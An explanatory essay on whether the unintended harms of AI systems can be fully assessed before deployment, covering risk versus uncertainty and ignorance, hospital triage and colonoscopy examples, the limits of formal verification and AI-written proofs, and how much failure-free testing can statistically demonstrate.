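# Can the unintended harms of AI be fully assessed in advance, and can a precautionary no-harm principle work?

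## What would it mean to assess every harm in advance?

Unintended harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is damage to people, rights or the environment that neither the makers nor the users of an AI system intended. To prevent it, developers and regulators commonly rely on risk assessment, which involves listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad each item is, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before an AI system goes into use, can anyone identify every unintended harm it may cause? And can a rule that forbids harm, or forbids use until someone has shown the system to be safe, guide decisions when knowledge of those harms is incomplete?

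### Harm that nobody aimed at

When a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour, the harm is unintended in the sense used here. Tricking a language model into writing malicious software doesn't count, because the user intends the damage and the developer's problem is how to stop a hostile user. The same model could be involved in both cases.

Faults account for only part of the harm. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, give the example of a system for detecting skin cancer, which may be more accurate than a doctor and still misdiagnose a patient, with possibly fatal results. They also discuss recommender systems, which choose videos, advertisements and products for people on large online platforms. A recommender is meant to predict what each user will like and show it to them. The worries about privacy, addiction and manipulation arise because it does this well,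 and to nearly everyone on the platform, so fixing its bugs would not remove those worries.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, are an older case of a product that did harm while working as designed, so inspecting refrigerators for defects would not have revealed the problem. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 study of past hazards, describes CFCs as fairly inert in normal conditions and less hazardous, by conventional standards, than the substances they replaced. It was 1974 before scientists proposed a mechanism by which such chemicals could deplete the ozone layer.

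### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The usual vocabulary for incomplete knowledge begins with the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. According to Knight, measuring a chance requires a group of similar cases. An insurer cannot tell whether a particular house will burn down, but can estimate from past records roughly how many in ten thousand will. When a situation is nearly unique, there are no similar cases to count.

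People often put numbers on unique events, as Knight acknowledged. He even accepted that the distinction may make no practical difference to someone facing a single decision. It matters in a risk assessment because other people have to rely on the figure, and they cannot check "a 5% chance" if there is no group of similar cases behind it.

Knight's terms, risk and uncertainty, both assume that somebody has thought of the outcome. He gave only a passing mention to events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it hardly makes sense to call them errors of judgment. Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992), in *Humankind and the Environment*, put such cases in a separate category, ignorance, and explained it with a day at the races. A racegoer who gives each horse a probability of winning is dealing with risk. The same person faces uncertainty if they know that bad weather could cancel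 the meeting but can't say how likely that is. Ignorance covers outcomes the racegoer never thought of, such as arriving to find that the racecourse has become a shopping mall.

The same distinctions apply to AI. For example, a hospital might install a triage model, a program that uses each arriving patient's age, symptoms and vital signs to determine how urgently a doctor should see them.

The model's error rate is a risk that the hospital can measure by running the model on thousands of past patients and counting how often it rates an urgent case as less urgent, an error known as under-triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four studies that had measured tools of this general kind in real use, with under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. All four tools followed rules or decision trees rather than using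 machine learning. The two rates count disagreements with a doctor or a nurse. None of the studies assessed adverse events, so they don't show how often under-triage harmed patients.

The effect on a neighbouring hospital is an uncertainty. Suppose some patients whom the model ranks low face long waits and leave for the emergency department across town. The planners can foresee this and can guess at the direction of its effect. *The Impact of Ambulance and Patient Diversion on Crowdedness* (Kao, Yang and Lin, 2015) describes a simulation built around the same concern, that diverting patients from one crowded department adds to the load on its neighbours and may crowd the whole region. The amount of harm is harder to estimate. The scoping review *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* covers ten papers on hospitals near a department that had shut. One-year mortality rose by 2.39%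 at neighbours that were already very full, with no such change at emptier ones. A closure is a far bigger shock than a triage model, and the planners have no record of similar installations to base their own estimate on.

Nobody at the hospital has considered how the model will affect the doctors' own habits. After a year of accepting its rankings, they may be worse at sorting patients without it. This is a case of ignorance, and a similar one occurred in colonoscopy. In one randomised trial, software that flags suspicious growths raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. An assessor with only that result would see a benefit and have no reason to ask about doctors' skill without the software. Budzyń and colleagues studied that question in Poland and found that detection in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4%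 to 22.4% after the software came into routine use, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the results a surprise (Fortune, 2025).

But a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such software, and found no significant loss of skill once it was gone. Thirteen doctors is a small sample, and the Polish comparison of before and after cannot rule out other causes. Still, for anyone who has read both studies, the loss of skill is now an uncertainty rather than a matter of ignorance, because the harm has been identified but has no reliable probability. The three categories describe what people know at a given date, so a harm can move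 from one to another even when the technology stays the same.

### Four demands in one phrase

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. If an assessor multiplies the two for each possible harm and adds up the results, the total is

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first harm on the list, s₁ its severity, and n the number of harms listed. To say that someone has fully assessed a system in advance is to make four claims about this sum. The list contains every harm. Each probability is reliable. People agree on each severity. And the system and its setting stay as they were when the assessor did the work, since otherwise the numbers describe something that no longer exists.

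Records of past incidents, knowledge from neighbouring disciplines, and the experience of people who work close to the system can all add harms to the list, but they can't show that the list is complete. The European Environment Agency distinguishes institutional ignorance, where the information exists somewhere in society but has not reached the people deciding, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. Asking more widely can reduce institutional ignorance. For example, a doctor who trains juniors might have warned the hospital about lost skill. If anything helps with societal ignorance, it is research and keeping choices flexible.

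Reliable probabilities need data from many similar cases, and there is often less of it than there seems to be. When Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the three comparable triage studies, with 1,303 patients in total, they estimated that 90.8% of decisions were safe, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 31.9% to 99.5%. The studies had used different definitions and settings, and the reviewers treat the pooled figure as exploratory. More studies do not always help. *Keep it complex* (2010), by Andy Stirling, a researcher on science advice, describes 63 studies on the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. This was one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison, and many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none. Yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

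AI is a younger field, and the risks of some AI systems are much easier to estimate than those of others. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) think it may be feasible to estimate the risks of systems built from explicit symbolic rules and used in controlled surroundings. They are much more doubtful about general-purpose systems, whose possible uses are so open-ended that assessors can hardly say who is exposed, let alone with what probability.

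Agreeing on severity is a different problem, because medical records can show what happened to a patient but not how much it should count. That depends on values, so the relevant evidence is what the people affected care about and where they and the experts disagree. In the triage studies, the 2% under-triage rate came from a Canadian study that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. The 17.2% rate came from a Finnish study with a broader definition, whose investigators reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found no patient whose safety had suffered. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a decision about what matters. Stirling calls disagreement over how to frame harms and benefits "ambiguity", and points out that "is this safe?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" are different regulatory questions. The European Environment Agency holds that no credible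 method can reduce the pros and cons of a choice to a single figure, partly because they fall on different groups of people. If that is right, the sum above helps identify what an assessment needs but is poorly suited to producing its final result.

An assessor can only assume beforehand that the system and its setting will stay the same. Evidence on whether they do comes from testing the system outside the place where it was developed and from monitoring it after release. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using. On independent validation it scored 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. Settings also change for reasons unrelated to the software. In England, patients sent general practices 2.7 million online consultation requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million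 in October 2025, according to figures that Alamoudi and colleagues cite. A triage tool tested on the earlier patients might well face a different mix of people two years later. The tool can also change its own setting if using it causes doctors to lose skill.

### Models and the applications built on them

In AI, a model is a trained mathematical system that turns an input into an output. An application is a product built around a model for a particular purpose, with its own instructions, data, screens and staff. The two often have different makers, and turning a model into an application can take very little work. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) turned seven general-purpose language models into triage tools by giving each the same one-paragraph instruction. They then gave the models 39,375 past cases from a hospital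 in Thessaloniki and compared the answers with the doctors' decisions.

Agreement between the models' urgency ratings and the doctors' ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When predicting which patients needed a hospital bed, the Chinese model Qwen identified about 79% of those the doctors admitted, while the quick-response version of GPT-5 identified fewer than 25%. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the individual scores matter less than how widely they varied. A hospital cannot rely on another product's assessment just because both products use a language model with the same instruction. A model's developer also cannot list the harms of every application in advance, because many of those applications do not exist yet.

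The developer also knows less about the model than a programmer knows about ordinary software. In a rule-based triage tool, a person wrote every rule and a colleague can read it. The developers of a neural network, the kind of system behind language models, write a training procedure instead. The procedure feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Large language models contain billions of these numbers, and typically no single number stands for a rule such as "see chest pain first". The developers choose the examples, the size of the network and the procedure, but they discover much of the model's behaviour by running it. Zanotti and colleagues note that language models in use have shown abilities that nobody could foresee during training.

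Readable rules would not remove the problem entirely. The four tools in the primary-care review had readable rules, but researchers still had to try the tools on patients to learn how often they went wrong. With a trained network, researchers also can't look up what the system will do in a given case before any trial.

### Why a "no" leaves the second question open

A precautionary rule could still be useful even if no assessment of a serious AI system can meet all four demands. The European Environment Agency uses CFCs and other artificial chemicals to answer the objection that nobody can guard against a harm that nobody has thought of. The makers of these chemicals could not have listed the ozone hole, but the chemicals were new, were known to persist in the environment, and would spread everywhere. From this alone, a regulator could have worked out that any problem would take many years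 to go away. Regulators therefore don't need a complete list of harms to be concerned about irreversibility. The hospital can apply the same reasoning by making sure it can switch the triage model off and still have staff who can sort patients themselves.

That argument supports the claim that it is possible to act under ignorance, but it does not show that any particular rule is good. A regulator needs far more knowledge to apply a rule that permits no harm at all than one that lets it act on reasonable grounds for concern, so incomplete assessment is a much bigger problem for the strict rule. Refusing a system also has effects that nobody can fully list. A hospital that turns down the triage model is left with the errors its staff make now, which it may never have measured either.

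Knowing whether AI's unintended harms can be fully assessed in advance does not settle whether a precautionary no-harm principle can work. Even if the hospital knew the probability and severity of every harm the model could cause, it would still have to decide whether faster treatment for most patients justifies a known number of dangerous delays for a few.

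## Can anyone prove that an AI system will do no harm?

For some software, engineers can prove that a particular kind of failure never happens, rather than only estimate how often it does. They use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification on every input the proof covers. A specification is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. If engineers could verify an AI system against the specification "causes no harm", they would not need to list its possible harms one by one.

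### How a proof about software works

A simple rule-based triage program might first read the patient's oxygen level. If the level is below 90%, the program rates the patient urgent and stops. Otherwise it works through a long series of other questions.

To verify the program, engineers first write a specification, which here is that every patient record with an oxygen level below 90% must be rated urgent. They also need a model of the system, a mathematical description of what each instruction does when the computer carries it out. They can then prove by cases that the program meets the specification. If the level is below 90%, the program sets the rating to urgent and stops, so nothing can change the rating afterwards. If the level is 90% or higher, any rating meets the specification. These two cases cover every possible record, including ones that no patient has ever produced, whereas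 a tester would have to try the records one at a time.

The proof still doesn't cover a faulty oxygen sensor, because the model takes the recorded oxygen level as its input. It also doesn't show that 90% is a sensible threshold, or that a doctor will come when the rating is urgent.

Proofs about real software are far too long to check by eye, so engineers write them in a formal language and use a small program called a proof checker, such as Rocq or Lean, to confirm every step. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Rocq to verify the kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The kernel is the core program that controls the hardware. They proved, as part of their main theorem, that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in reply. Their model of the computer,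 which is built on an open processor design called RISC-V, includes the separate stages of a single instruction and what happens in a power cut. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, and the kernel is 6,657 lines.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge that their theorem limits what the computer may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. The proof doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. The result also holds only if the hardware model is right, and they found a bug in the part they had taken from RISC-V's standards body.

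### Why no general test for harm can exist

Nobody can write a program that examines any other program and always determines correctly whether it will do harm. The proof builds on an older result about whether programs stop.

Alan Turing's halting problem is to determine, given a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If a procedure, H, always got this right, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D would then do the opposite, running forever if H's answer was "stops" and stopping if H's answer was "runs forever". If D were given its own text, H's answer about D would be wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

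*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the halting problem to argue that a perfect harm checker is impossible. Suppose someone had such a checker. For any program T and input I, they could write a program W that runs T on I in complete isolation and then, if T stops, deletes a hospital's patient records. Because T is isolated, only the deletion can do damage, so W is harmful exactly when T stops. Running the checker on W would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. This would work for every T and I, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. The argument works for any harmful act that takes a finite time.

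Rice's theorem, a more general result, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem applies only to what programs compute. Properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, are often easy to decide.

It is easier to prove that a program is harmful than to prove that it is harmless. To confirm that W is harmful, an observer can run it in a simulation and wait. If T stops after a million steps, W deletes the simulated records, which confirms the harm. If T is still running after a million steps, the deletion might come at the next step or never.

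Any fixed set of proof rules that never proves anything false will fail to prove some harmless programs harmless. If it could prove them all, an observer could run W on one computer while a second computer searched through all possible proofs in order. Eventually either the records would disappear or the second computer would find a proof that W is harmless, and the observer would again have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

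### What the impossibility result leaves open

All of this concerns a single method that must work on every possible program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) expresses deep scepticism about containing powerful AI, but points out that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues holds only for arbitrary programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) similarly notes that any procedure for deciding the halting problem must fail on infinitely many cases but can still be right about some. The oxygen rule in the triage tool is one case where a proof is easy.

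A regulator has to judge the particular system that a company submits, and could refuse any system submitted without a proof. This would sometimes block a harmless or beneficial system, an error called wrongful prohibition. But the halting problem would not make the rule unworkable, because the company would have to supply the proof and the regulator would only have to check it.

Engineers can also design systems to be verifiable. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of the idea, replies to people who invoke the halting problem that engineers who do this don't need to be able to verify software in general. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that this would not help with a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human. They said verification worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas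 a superintelligence would use an unrestricted programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

The point about programming languages looks weaker than it did in 2016. Most of xv6 is in C, an ordinary general-purpose language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem even covers the case where a user runs an unknown program inside a sandbox, which restricts what the program can do. The program may print anything on the screen, but the kernel stays safe. The point about the state of the world has held up much better, since a proof about a system that acts on the world needs some mathematical description of that world.

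A neural network that turns an input of limited length into an answer of fixed length avoids the halting problem altogether. It carries out a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. The number of possible inputs is finite, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice, suppose a language model reads text in pieces, with 50,000 possible pieces, and consider only prompts that are exactly 100 pieces long. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Testing a sample supports only a prediction about the rest, as Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain. (An AI agent that could go on acting forever, with unlimited memory, would bring the halting problem back, but its makers can set a limit on its steps.)

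Even a computer that could test all 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts would need a way to recognise a harmful answer, and nobody has a formula for harm. Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop could not point to one concise definition of safety, according to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). They noted that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because people typically can't express them as equations. One of their examples is a robot that spills water. The spill matters little in a laboratory but much more in the home of someone who needs assistance, though a description of the robot's movements might be identical in both places.

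### Does complexity put some safe behaviour beyond proof?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a further limit, which would apply even to checking a single action. Hasan represents one interaction with an AI system as a binary string x, which contains the input, the system's output and the policy that the output must satisfy. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the string's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a million coin tosses.

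Hasan's theorem is that, for any fixed and reliable set of proof rules, once n is large enough, nobody can prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose someone could prove, for some x, that K(x) is greater than a billion. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print the x that appears in it. The program needs only the search procedure and the number a billion, which takes little space to write down, so it would be far shorter than a billion digits. Since this program prints x, K(x) is not greater than a billion. The proved statement would therefore be false, which is impossible if the rules of proof are reliable.

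The theorem is correct, but its proof doesn't depend on P(x) and works just as well if P(x) is replaced with "x consists of zeros and ones". The obstacle is that nobody can prove a particular string is highly complex, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974. A safety verifier needs to prove only P(x), and the theorem does not address whether P(x) alone can be proved.

Hasan nevertheless concludes, in a corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This is false for any policy that a program can always check in a finite time, because a record of the check serves as a proof, however complex the string is. Suppose the input is a camera image from a self-driving car, full of random noise, the output is a speed of 30 km/h, and the policy is that the speed must not exceed 50 km/h. The noise makes the string as a whole extremely complex, but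 a verifier only has to compare 30 with 50 to prove compliance.

Some policies are undecidable, such as "this program will never delete the records, however long it runs". For such policies, some compliant cases have no proof of compliance, but the halting problem is enough to show this without an argument from complexity.

Hasan proposes that each output carry its own proof of compliance. If the corollary were true, this remedy would fail in exactly the cases that motivate it, because no valid proof would exist. Since the corollary is false for decidable policies, the remedy is reasonable for them, provided that the proof is about the right property. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a response came from the model a provider had committed to using. A hospital could use such a proof to confirm that nobody had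 secretly substituted a cheaper model, but the proof would be equally valid if the right model gave dangerous medical advice.

### What researchers have proved so far

Much of the work on proving properties of neural networks concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. One method is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a simple skin-cancer detector takes two brightness values, a and b, and computes the score 3a − 2b, where a positive score means "refer to a specialist". If a can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and b anything from 0.1 to 0.3, then the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The score is always positive, so every image within those ranges leads to a referral. For a real network, a verifier calculates the ranges layer by layer. They tend to widen along the way, and in a large network they can become too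 wide to prove anything, even if the answer never actually changes.

There are only rough estimates of how large a network this kind of work can handle. *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, a wiki page last edited in January 2026, puts the limit at about a million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the size of the leading models at more than a trillion.

The properties proved are also narrow. *Science of Safe AI* points out that robustness research on computer vision often considers small numerical changes to an image, whereas in practice the changes come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene. A proof of robustness also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a network that misses the same tumour in every slightly altered version of a scan would still count as robust.

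Proofs about conventional software have advanced much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the proofs as part of a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Because a fuzz test can only show that the library survived the inputs it received, Claude had to prove that it would survive every possible input.

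EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each cover one entry point, the place where a test feeds data into a library. Each proof establishes that the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. It applies only to a single-threaded program for a RISC-V processor, running with a fixed amount of memory on a modelled version of Linux. It does not rule out other bugs in the library, so an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down could still meet the proven standard.

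The choice of processor also matters because the proofs are about machine code, which differs when a library is compiled for another kind of chip. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V ones and harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's post, Leip's company and a partner announced a first proof of their own for an x86 program.

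These limits have had practical consequences. AI agents built a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which its author had Claude attack the program with more than 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the application code. It did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software on which every Lean program depends. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either problem. The experiment is good evidence that verification works where engineers apply it, and that users can still encounter bugs in the surrounding unverified code.

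### Who describes the world, and who defines harm?

In 2024, Dalrymple and others proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that would extend formal proof to AI systems that act in the world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

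For the hospital's triage model, the world model would have to describe how long patients wait at each level of urgency and how their conditions develop while they wait. The specification might require the chance of a patient dying because of a delay to stay below one in 100,000 visits. The guarantee can therefore be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm. The halting problem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof is about one system that its designers have chosen.

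Critics concentrate on the other two parts. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model is close enough to the real world. The speaker would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that hoping for formal guarantees goes far beyond what structural engineers do when they use models to calculate the forces on a bridge. It also points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

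The commenter who defended designing for proof disputes this last point, arguing that scientists do completely understand the fundamental laws behind everyday life. Even if that is right, nobody can calculate from particle physics how long a patient with chest pain can safely wait. A world model of a hospital has to rely on medical records and on assumptions about what staff and patients will do, so the uncertainties that make risk assessment difficult would reappear as assumptions of the proof. Hospitals also have no written description like the one engineers follow when they build a processor, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug even in a model of a processor.

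The critics have the stronger argument about harm in general, but their objection is much weaker when engineers have built the relevant part of the world themselves and can define the property to be proved exactly. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among priorities for AI security. One aim would be to prevent an AI system from sending out data without authorisation. Engineers can define which data may cross which connection without first settling what counts as harm.

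The hospital could do something similar by placing a small conventional program between the triage model and the waiting list. If a patient's oxygen level is below 90%, this program marks the patient as urgent, whatever the model's output. Engineers can prove that this rule holds for every possible output without analysing the network, so the network's size makes no difference. The guarantee covers only patients whose recorded oxygen level is low, and everyone else still depends on the unverified model.

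### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software was the amount of work it took. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers who verified the seL4 operating system kernel spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel. With AI agents writing the proofs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to verify xv6, including building their framework. They still had to supply the overall plan and much of the structure, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

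Language models make mistakes, but that matters less when they write machine-checked proofs than almost anywhere else. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker will reject an invalid proof and force the AI agent to try again. According to Langley, once the statement being proved is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains, at least in theory.

Getting the statement right is the harder part to automate. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that works on formal verification, gives an example. A researcher asked an AI system to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translation specified that x was a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic any conclusion follows from an impossible condition.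 The false claim had therefore become provable, and a proof checker would have accepted a proof of it.

Tolmach and Klaus also cite larger studies. In one, an AI agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI models' descriptions of real software systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching what the code did. The company has an interest in the conclusion that specifications need expert attention, but the figures come from other researchers, and they may well improve as models do.

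Better models won't help as much where people have never settled what the statement should be. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that even Python, a programming language, has no precise written definition, so in practice it means whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython into Lean function by function, and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. There is no existing program against which to test a definition of harm.

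For now, researchers who use AI-written proofs tend to keep humans in control of the statements being proved. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, had agents construct the proofs for part of a decompression program, while people controlled the models and specifications. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a much larger project at Google on the software behind the Signal messaging service. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which others have to trust or read for themselves. Reading those 26,000 lines is slow but feasible, and security experts broadly know what a messaging service should keep secret.

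Proofs that are easy to produce would help the hospital much less. Before anyone could prove the triage model safe, the hospital would have to state which delays count as harm, for which patients, and how likely those delays are allowed to be. If it left out the gradual loss of its doctors' own skill, the proof checker would still accept the proof.

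## How much can testing show before release?

A hospital that can't prove its triage model is safe can still test it. Testing only needs people or programs that can identify a bad result, not a mathematical definition of harm. How much the tests can establish depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean run unlikely. By the usual standard, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less:

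(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, no more than about 5% of such test runs would come out clean. That is different from a 95% probability that the system is safe.

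Suppose a developer gives a chatbot 30 million test prompts and finds no harmful answers. This supports a rate of harmful answers below 1 in 10 million. If people then have a billion exchanges a day with the chatbot, a rate of 1 in 10 million would mean 100 harmful answers a day. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To support a rate below one harmful answer a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a harmful answer. In general, it takes about 3N tests without a failure to support an average of less than one failure in N uses, so the tests must outnumber the uses they are meant to cover.

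If the system fails once during testing, the number of tests required rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, or from 30 million prompts to 47 million for the chatbot. No number of clean tests can show that the failure rate is zero, so testing alone can't show that a system complies with a rule that permits no harm at all.

A person or an automated system also has to judge the 30 million answers. If that judge misses half of the harmful ones at random, the clean run supports only the conclusion that the rate is below 1 in 5 million, or 200 harmful answers a day. If the judge always misses one kind of harm, the tests provide no information about that kind, however many are run.

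### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, gathering evidence for that rate would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that nobody had a method for showing in advance that complex software met ultrahigh dependability requirements. Combining tests with other evidence, such as backup systems and a record of good engineering practice, could support stronger claims, but for some real applications these still fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Society could use such software with limited confidence or decline to use it. It could also set a less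 demanding requirement, at least at first, and treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies around the clock would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

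An alternative is to measure how quickly a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, and then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

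They found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. Chatbots share part of this advantage, because a developer can run millions of test conversations at once. But millions of users can also talk to the chatbot at once, so there are more opportunities for failure too.

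In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very long periods of testing. But a simulated test is only as reliable as the software that runs it and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is correct. Doubts about these two matter more once the number of tests is no longer the main limit. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor could fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the earlier Sizewell B.

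Some readers thought Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They denied this, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. Some engineers objected more fundamentally that design faults can't be given probabilities at all, and that trying to do so invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a number. They considered it a benefit of the method that it can show, before a system goes into use, when there are only weak grounds for confidence. This seems right, since a regulator who refuses to estimate the failure rate still has to decide whether to let the system operate.

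### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Road safety is unusually well suited to testing because governments already count deaths and miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The failure rate per mile is therefore p = 0.0000000109, and the formula gives

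n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A company would have to drive all of those miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Any real fleet will probably have some deaths, and its makers will want to show that it is better than human drivers. Both make the task much harder, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

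| What the fleet has to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

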